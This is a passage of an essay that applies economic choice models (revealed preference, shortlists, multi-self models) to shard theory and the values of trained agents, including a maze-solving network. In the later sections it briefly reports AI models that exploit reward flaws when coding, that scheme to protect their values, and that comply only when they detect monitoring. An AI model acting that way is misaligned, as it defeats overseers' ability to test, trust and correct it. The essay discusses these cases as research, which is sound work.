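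A single ordering with independent noise or occasional slips satisfies this condition. Apesteguia and Ballester acknowledge that models in which people overlook good options can violate it. The arbitrator also violates it if fairness is the true ordering, because fairness ranks a above c but the arbitrator never chooses a when c is available. Lu and Netzer extend the method to consumers choosing within a budget and find that a version of the condition holds for some models of behaviour but not others.

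### Starting from how the person chose

In the model-based approach, the analyst assumes a process that turns preferences into choices, then asks which preferences could have produced the data. *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2012) gives the example of a person who always sees options a, b and c in alphabetical order. On Mondays the person takes c if it is available, and otherwise a. On Fridays the person takes a if it is available, and otherwise c.

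Bernheim and Rangel's relation leaves a and c unranked. But suppose the person takes the first option that is good enough, or the best one available if none is, and has higher standards on some days than on others. On Mondays the person passes over a and takes c, so a is not good enough that day. Whether c is good enough or only the best available, it is better than a. The person also takes a over b on Mondays even though a is not good enough, so b is not good enough either, and a is better than b. The only ordering that fits, from best to worst, is c, a, b.

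A shortlist is the obvious process to assume for the arbitrator. Economists usually interpret the second criterion as the person's preference and the first as a limit on what they consider. If both criteria are transitive, the only pair that fits the choices is Pareto dominance followed by fairness, so on this interpretation the arbitrator prefers a to b and b to c.

Other processes lead to other conclusions. In the limited attention model, removing an option can change the choice only if the person had noticed it. Removing c from the full menu changes the arbitrator's choice from b to a. From this we can conclude only that the arbitrator noticed c and prefers b to it. In the overwhelming choice model, where people miss options because the menu is too long, we can conclude only that the arbitrator prefers a to b. The arbitrator noticed b among three options, so would also have noticed it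 when choosing between a and b, but chose a.

### Orderings as voters

Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman proposed in 2007 that a person makes every choice by combining all of their orderings with a voting rule, rather than by following just one ordering for each menu.

Seven voters can produce the arbitrator's choices. Three rank the options b, c, a, two rank them a, b, c, and two rank them c, a, b. In pairs, a beats b by four votes to three, b beats c by five to two, and c beats a by five to two. When all three options are available, the most voters rank b first.

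As Rubinstein and Salant describe it, Green and Hojman rank one option above another only if the orderings that could have produced the choices agree. These seven voters don't all agree on any pair, and neither would any other set of voters that produced the same choices by majority vote on every pair. The shares of votes for a over b, b over c, and c over a can sum to at most 200 percent, for the same reason as the choice rates in a mixture of orderings. If one share were 100 percent, the other two would sum to at most 100 percent, so they couldn't both be above half.

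Apesteguia and Ballester treat Green and Hojman's criterion as identical to Bernheim and Rangel's. Under majority voting, Green and Hojman's criterion is stricter, since Bernheim and Rangel's ranks two of the arbitrator's three pairs. Bernheim and Rangel point out that the two approaches can differ even when one ordering explains every choice. For example, if five voters share one ordering and two have the reverse, the five win on every menu, so the choices are consistent even though the voters disagree about every pair.

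### The same choices with different motives

The methods give these verdicts on the arbitrator's four choices:

| Method | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | b over c, and c over a |
| minimal swaps, all menus equally frequent | b, c, a |
| minimal swaps, {a, b} and {b, c} five times as frequent as the others | a, b, c |
| transitive shortlist, second criterion as the preference | a, b, c |
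| limited attention | b over c |
| overwhelming choice | a over b |
| unanimity among majority voters | nothing |

The dieter with limited willpower and the arbitrator want different things, but they make the same choices, with salad as a, the sandwich as b and cake as c. Any method that uses only the choices must therefore produce the same result for both.

The dieter's second criterion is a good guide to what the dieter wants. The dieter would like to eat lightly and takes cake over salad only because the cake is too tempting. Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks cake above salad, which seems wrong. In the arbitrator's case, option c gives the two people £100 and £50, while option a gives them £40 each. The arbitrator cares about fairness but puts the Pareto criterion first, so c is better than a by the arbitrator's own standards. Here Bernheim and Rangel's relation gives the right ranking,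 and it would be a mistake to treat the second criterion as the arbitrator's true preference.

To solve this problem, an analyst who knows that both people use a shortlist still has to know whether each person values the first criterion or is hindered by it.

### The dispute over models

Bernheim and Rangel think choices should guide welfare judgments "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". An ordering fitted to the choices only summarizes them, so it can't settle a conflict between them. The disagreements in the table support this argument. Shortlisting, limited attention and overwhelming choice all explain the arbitrator's choices perfectly, so the welfare judgment depends largely on which of them the analyst picks.

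Rubinstein and Salant object that a criterion which respects every choice ranks few pairs of options, and fewer as the data grow. One new choice of y when x is available removes the ranking of x above y. If we instead assume a process by which preferences produce choices, more data can only narrow the set of possible preferences or refute the assumption.

They also show that unanimous evidence can be misleading. Suppose someone ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and as d, b, a, c on another. Both rankings put b above a. But suppose that whenever this person wrongly reverses two options, they also reverse everything between them. Only two true orderings are then possible, c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c, and both put a above b. If the first is correct, the person reversed only a and b on the first occasion and the whole ordering on the second. This is unlikely, but it proves that agreement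 among the observed orderings is not enough to establish what the person prefers.

In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti (2014) also argue for the model-based approach and discuss its problems. In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira quotes their point that welfare economists need a reliable "way to disrespect choice".

Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to exclude some choices from the data used to judge welfare, such as choices made when someone was confused or manipulated, if the analyst states and justifies the exclusion. But an analyst who excludes a dieter's choice of cake over salad must already believe that temptation caused it. The approach avoids a model of how people choose only when the analyst has no reason to distrust any of the choices.

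The model-based approach has its own weak point, because it assumes that a consistent preference exists to be found. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize behavioural economists for assuming that a rational agent is hidden behind each person's inconsistent choices. The arbitrator illustrates the problem. Nothing distorts the arbitrator's judgment, yet the considered verdicts on the three pairs form a cycle, so no single ordering can represent them all.

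The model-based camp is right that an analyst can't identify mistakes without some account of how they arise. But that account needs evidence beyond the choices themselves, such as what the dieter says about cake. Without such evidence, Bernheim and Rangel's caution is the better policy.

### How much a shortlist reveals

Even if a shortlist is the right model, an observer may learn little about the second criterion from the choices. Dutta and Horan study which comparisons an observer can assign to each criterion, which they consider essential for meaningful welfare analysis.

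In every shortlist method that explains the arbitrator's choices, the second criterion ranks *a* above *b*, but Bernheim and Rangel's relation does not rank the two.

The place of c in the second criterion's ranking is less certain. If the first criterion need not be transitive, the second could rank the options a, b, c; a, c, b; or c, a, b. So we can conclude that the arbitrator prefers a to c only if we assume that the first criterion is transitive.

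A perfectly consistent person reveals even less. If someone always follows one ordering, the first criterion could be that ordering, leaving only one item on every shortlist. The second criterion would then never make a difference, so it could be anything. Freer and Nosratabadi (2024), in *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, prove that this problem affects a large class of two-stage models, including limited attention. Although these models are meant to generalize rational choice, we can use them to infer people's preferences only when their choices violate it.

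Freer and Nosratabadi measured the problem with data from an experiment in which 113 students at Waseda University in Japan chose among plans for receiving 2,400 yen in instalments over five months. There were ten plans, and each student chose from 20 menus. Under the standard model, which treats every choice as revealing a preference, the students' choices revealed 63 percent of the 45 possible comparisons between plans on average. Under the best of the four two-stage models, shortlisting with transitive criteria, they revealed 2 percent, about one comparison per student.

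Adding the assumption that at least two options always reach the second stage raised the figure to around 20 percent in all the models. Both options in a pair then reach the second stage, so every choice from a pair reveals a preference. But this means choices from pairs can't form a cycle, so the assumption makes preferences easier to infer by ruling out people like the arbitrator and the dieter.

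### When to leave two options unranked

Leaving two options unranked is sometimes the correct answer. Bernheim and Rangel discuss someone who chooses one option in advance and the other when the time comes. Suppose a person orders fruit for tomorrow's lunch, but takes cake when choosing at the table. One could argue that the earlier choice is better because the person was not yet tempted, or that the later one is better because people can't fully appreciate a pleasure in advance. We can't tell from the two choices which view is right.

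Bernheim and Rangel also give the example of a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever the shop has only one other flavour, but buys nothing when it has thirty. Buying nothing may be best for the shopper, who chose it when faced with the large display. Strawberry may also be best, since the shopper took it over each of the other flavours when the decision was easier. They count both as acceptable outcomes.

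In these examples, better evidence about the process might still let an analyst rank the options. If the shopper says that thirty flavours were too many to compare, the case for strawberry becomes much stronger. Such evidence won't help when the orderings represent motives the person endorses equally. Someone who ranks flats by size on some days and by price on others may have no further preference about which should take priority. An analyst who ranked a large, expensive flat against a small, cheap one would be choosing between size and price for them.

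## Do these models describe contextual values in trained agents?

Someone who ranks flats by size on some days and by price on others has two motives, and something about the day determines which one prevails. According to shard theory, training gives artificial agents motives that depend on context in the same way. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the theory in 2022, mainly to explain how people acquire values.

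### What shard theory claims

*Shard Theory*, an overview from the same year, starts from reinforcement learning, in which a reward strengthens the computations in a neural network that were active before it. In its example, a baby moves at random until a lollipop reaches his tongue. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the circuits that were just active, such as one that reaches for a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field. That circuit is then more likely to activate when he next sees a red lollipop, and to lead to another reward. If crying tends to bring lollipops within reach, the reward strengthens the crying circuit too, and the two circuits become linked. A shard is a circuit of this kind, or a group of linked ones, that influences behaviour in the contexts that activate it.

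Small shards are little more than reflexes, but large ones can plan, and the overview models the large ones as parties to a negotiation. It also treats shards as the terms of a utility function that is too big for any brain to store whole. If the negotiation worked perfectly, the agent would behave roughly as if it maximized one blended utility function, so having shards does not necessarily imply inconsistent choices. If it worked less well, a person might carefully avoid bars but drink heavily once alcohol is in sight.

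According to the overview, shard theory will probably fail. One difficulty is that it doesn't explain well why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older.

### The mouse and the cheese

The best-known early evidence comes from a neural network that steers a mouse through mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied this network, which Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right corner.

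Mini and colleagues tried to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner fork at some square. Always guessing yes was right 71.4 percent of the time. A regression on three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time, with almost 40 percent fewer errors. The distances were from the corner to the cheese, and from the fork to the cheese in steps and in a straight line. An earlier post about the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports similar figures from 10,000 mazes: 83.3 percent, compared with 69.1 percent for always guessing the cheese.

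A single ordering could explain the effect of walking distance by ranking "cheese after five steps" above the corner and "cheese after fifty steps" below it, so this effect is not evidence of several orderings. But the mouse is also less likely to go for cheese that is farther away in a straight line, even when the walk is the same length, and even though the network sees the whole maze at once. Straight-line distance does not change how long such a walk takes, so it resembles a frame in Salant and Rubinstein's sense. The researchers had used shard theory to predict the effect of straight-line distance.

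They also found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network show where the cheese is. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. When the researchers replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with those from a maze with the cheese in a different place, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels to a large value often drew the mouse to the corresponding spot in the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably has other circuits that respond to it.

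This is good evidence that the network learned an influence tied to the cheese, and no record of the mouse's choices could have provided it. The evidence that the network has exactly two shards is weaker. According to the post, the researchers had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed other behaviour as exceptions. They later decided this was a mistake, because the agent's goals are richer than those two. The main analysis also covers only forks between two destinations, so it doesn't test IIA.

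### Values that survive later training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how such goals form. They trained 298 agents to reach a goal object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents had one goal, and others had two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair.

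Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second, even if the second goal lacked those features. Features that both goals shared became more valuable. Features found only in the second goal gained less value than they would have without the shared features.

Brown and Young explain these results with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the value of the goal to a fixed level and divides the increase among the goal's features. In the full model, some features gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. The table shows a simpler version in which every feature starts at zero, the fixed level is 4, and the goal's features share each increase equally.

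| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Red cross | Black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

After both stages, this agent prefers the red cross, although it was trained most recently on the black one. With real agents, a version of the model that ignores stage order fits almost as well, so order has a fairly small effect overall.

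These results support shard theory's claim that early values can persist through later training. But adding up feature values gives a single ordering. When Brown and Young gave each object one score, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent reached more often in 89.7 percent of the pairs left out of the fit. A single ordering therefore seems enough to describe most of the agents' preferences, even though several learned influences seem to shape them.

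However, the design could have hidden some dependence on context. The 100 attempts with each pair took place in different mazes, so an agent that went for whichever object looked closer would appear indifferent between the two. The agents also never faced three objects at once, so the experiment could not show whether adding a third object would change how they ranked the other two.

### Will capable systems have contextual values?

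*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* extends similar ideas to more capable systems. It proposes that contexts can activate learned patterns, and that a pattern gains influence if training rewards the behaviour it causes. One example is a model that tries to exploit flaws in its reward when coding but behaves well in chat.

The same work gives a reason to expect fewer such divisions in future. If an agent has no suitable motive for a new training environment but can work out which actions will earn a reward, training strengthens a more general motive, such as seeking reward itself. *Physics of RL* formalizes this argument with a toy model, but the argument requires that what the agent learns in one environment carry over to others. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, so one motive for each kind could be enough.

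### Translating shards into orderings

The simplest translation treats each shard as an ordering and whatever activates it as a frame or a feature of the menu. The agent then chooses the available option that ranks highest in the active ordering.

This translation works well for the model that exploits its reward only when coding. The model has one ordering in the coding frame and another in the chat frame, so the claim can be tested within each. Unlike a mixture of orderings, the translation also specifies when each ordering applies.

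It can still be hard to tell whether a value is inactive or just not at stake. *The behavioral selection model* gives the example of Claude 3 Opus, which schemes to protect animal welfare in some contexts and its own harmlessness in others. It may have a different value in each context, or it may have both values all the time when only one is at stake in each context.

### When two shards are active at once

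The translation assumes that one shard decides alone, while in shard theory several can influence the same decision. A simple way to model this is to give option x the total value

V(x) = Σ_k a_k u_k(x),

where u_k(x) is how much shard k favours x, and a_k is how active that shard is in the current context.

Two hypothetical cleaning robots, A and B, each have a shard for speed and a shard for thoroughness. In both robots, a quick clean scores 10 for speed and 0 for thoroughness, and a deep clean scores the reverse. A normal clean scores 7 on each measure in robot A, but 4 on each in robot B. The speed shard is more active when someone is waiting to use the kitchen, and the thoroughness shard when there is a spill.

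| Context | Weight on speed | Weight on thoroughness | Quick | Normal (A) | Normal (B) | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone waiting | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| spill | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

In the first two contexts, the robots make the same choices, and each context's ordering is that of the more active shard. When someone is waiting and there is also a spill, robot A does a normal clean. Neither shard ranks that option first, so switching between their orderings can't produce this choice from the full menu. For robot B, the quick clean and the deep clean tie for first. The two robots' shards have the same orderings, and the robots behave differently only because their shards differ in how strongly they favour a normal clean, which an ordering can't express.

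An analyst could still describe robot A by giving each context its own ordering, since the totals rank the options in every context. But those orderings would no longer correspond to shards. Robot A has two shards but needs three orderings for these three contexts. As the weight moves from one shard to the other, each pair of options can change places at most once, so two shards can produce up to N(N − 1)/2 + 1 orderings of N options, or 46 orderings of ten options.

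The number of orderings can also be smaller than the number of learned influences. In Brown and Young's model, ten variables determine the values of all the features, but every agent has one ordering. And a single mechanism, such as a rule of always choosing the second-cheapest wine, can require several orderings. So we can't use r(c) to count an agent's shards.

An agent with shards also doesn't have to violate IIA. If activation depends only on the surroundings, the weights stay the same when the menu changes, and one ordering explains all the choices in that context. An option may also activate a shard without causing a violation. Suppose the sight of cheese activates a shard that adds value only to cheese. Cheese then has the same total value on every menu that includes it, so one ordering is enough. The agent violates IIA only if an option activates a shard that changes how two other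 options compare, as frog's legs do in the restaurant.

### History, unfamiliar options and changing shards

Something that happened long before the choice may also activate a shard. The maze network has no memory, so the current image is its entire context. But a language model's context includes everything earlier in the conversation, so two conversations that end with the same question could activate different shards.

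Choice theory also takes the set of alternatives as given, but with a trained agent the analyst often has to decide what the alternatives are. The maze network only outputs probabilities for the next step. "Cheese" and "corner" are the researchers' descriptions of where a series of steps leads, and the mouse sometimes reaches neither. Brown and Young allow for this with a third outcome, in which the agent reaches no object within 200 steps.

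An agent's shards might also affect which options it can recognize. According to *Shard Theory*, a shard can have its own concepts, which guide behaviour only once the shard is active. While the shard is inactive, the agent might overlook options that depend on those concepts. This is closer to limited attention than to switching between orderings.

Training changes an agent's shards, whereas the orderings in a choice model are fixed. An agent's current shards may also influence which ones it has later. The overview describes someone who turns down a place at a top law school because they dislike their own egotistical streak and expect the school to strengthen it. A frame-based model could describe how this person would choose at the school and elsewhere. But it takes the frame as given, so it can't explain why the person avoids the school.

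### Adding more frames

An analyst can address many of these problems by defining frames more finely, with a separate ordering for each combination of triggers or each conversation history. At the extreme, this makes the model impossible to refute. Even a moderate number of triggers requires a lot of data, because ten triggers that can each be present or absent make 1,024 frames, and without further assumptions the analyst can't use choices in one frame to infer the ordering in another.

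Adding more frames doesn't help explain the law school example, because the person is choosing which frame to be in. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi mention models by Kreps (1979) and by Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) in which one self decides which menu another self will choose from. These models come closer to describing the example, but they add a stage to the decision, and testing them requires data on choices both between menus and from them.

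### Models that combine the orderings

Bhardwaj and LiCalzi call a choice "unowned" when a procedure that combines several rankings can pick an option that none of them puts first. Robot A's normal clean is an example. Several economic models allow such choices, and these models are closer to shard theory than switching is.

One of these models is the bargaining rule that de Clippel and Eliaz studied in *Reason-based choice* (2012), which picks the median candidate for Kalai and colleagues' voter. For the cleaning robots, with one point for every available option that an ordering ranks lower, the scores are:

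| Option | Points for speed | Points for thoroughness | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| quick clean | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| normal clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| deep clean | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The normal clean wins as a compromise because the lower of its two scores is higher than the lower score of any other option. De Clippel and Eliaz use this rule to explain both the attraction effect and the compromise effect. In experiments on the compromise effect, subjects typically split about evenly between two options when each is better in one respect. If the experimenter adds a third option that makes one of the original two a compromise, most subjects choose the compromise. In a 1989 study by Simonson, the same group of people showed both effects to about the same degree.

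The rule and a weighted sum of shards make different predictions. Under the rule, any two of the three cleans tie when only those two are available, and the normal clean is the sole choice only when all three are. Under a weighted sum, when both triggers are present, robot A also prefers the normal clean when it is paired with either of the others. An agent that showed no preference within any pair but consistently chose one option from all three would therefore fit de Clippel and Eliaz's model better.

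De Clippel and Eliaz also show that choices largely determine the two orderings, except for which is which and how they rank options that don't affect the choice. But the rule always gives the orderings equal weight and ignores how strongly each favours an option. It can't explain why robot A does a quick clean when someone is waiting, or why robot B never does a normal one.

Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, study a much broader class of models, in which a person combines several utility functions in every choice, in a way that can depend on the menu. For example, an agent that books travel might score each option for cheapness and comfort, weight each score by the gap between the highest and lowest scores for that quality on the menu, and add the results.

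| Option | Cheapness | Comfort | Total without the minibus | Total with the minibus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coach | 3 | 3 | 15 | 24 |
| train | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| minibus | 0 | 0 | not available | 0 |

When only the coach and the train are available, the agent gives cheapness a weight of 3 and comfort a weight of 2, so it books the coach. Adding an uncomfortable minibus that costs as much as the train raises the weight on comfort to 5, so the agent switches to the train. This violates IIA, even though the coach and the train keep the same scores for cheapness and comfort.

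Such models are hard to test because they can explain so many patterns of choice. Ambrus and Rozen prove that unless the researcher limits the number of utility functions, there are typically no choices that could refute the model, even if the researcher knows exactly how the functions combine. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, a working-paper version, shows that under an assumption called scale-invariance, at most five utility functions are generically needed for each violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. An agent with 20 violations would therefore need no more than about 100 utility functions. Because this is an upper limit, it is not evidence that the agent has anything like 100 shards.

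Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need a separate source of reliable information about the number of selves. For a trained agent, this information could come from its training history or from studying the network directly.

Whether influences combine or take turns also matters for language models. Chawla and colleagues describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts", in which a weighted combination of perspectives produces each answer. But in the mixture they fitted, each answer comes from one component. If the components' scores were added with fixed weights before each choice, a single Bradley–Terry model would be enough. So if their extra components are real, they are evidence that the influences take turns, or at least that their weights vary.

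### Can a model work without matching the mechanism?

One defence of ordering-based models is that they only have to describe how an agent behaves, not what happens inside it. Chawla and colleagues defend their mixture this way. *The behavioral selection model* takes the same position about motivations, using them to predict an AI's decisions without assuming that any mechanism inside the AI resembles a motivation.

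This is a good defence if the aim is to predict choices in familiar contexts. Suppose an ordering is fitted to a robot's past choices when someone is waiting. If it also predicts the robot's choices from new menus of the same options in that context, it doesn't matter how many shards produced the ordering.

The defence is weaker when the context is new. If an observer has seen robots A and B only when a person was waiting or there was a spill, but never both, the two robots will have behaved identically. To predict what each will do when both happen at once, the observer has to know whether the shards combine and how strongly each one favours a normal clean, which a list of orderings doesn't specify.

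The same problem arises in safety testing. *From personas to intentions* contrasts a model that helps because it prioritizes the user's benefit with one that complies only when there are signs of monitoring. If those signs are present in every test, both models may make the same choices, and a single ordering will fit both. In that case, testers can't predict from the results what the second model will do when nobody seems to be watching.

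A model can sometimes predict behaviour in new contexts without fully describing the mechanism, though. Brown and Young's networks have 4.8 million parameters each, but their model of feature values has only ten variables per agent and doesn't describe the circuits. After they fitted its shared settings to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. It could do this because it represents how strongly an agent values each feature, how those values combine, and how training changes them. Dietrich and List's method of predicting choices from the properties of the options also depends on assumptions about what carries over to a new context.

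Researchers need to know something about the mechanism to predict the effect of changing the network itself. The maze researchers recorded the network's internal activity in the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference from the network's activity as the mouse moved. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right.

A similar intervention could help test whether an agent switches between orderings or combines them. If researchers could suppress robot A's speed shard, the robot's choices would reveal the thoroughness shard's ordering, and suppressing the thoroughness shard would reveal the speed shard's ordering. They could then leave both shards active and offer all three cleans. If the robot chose the normal clean, that would rule out switching between those two orderings, since neither ranks it first.
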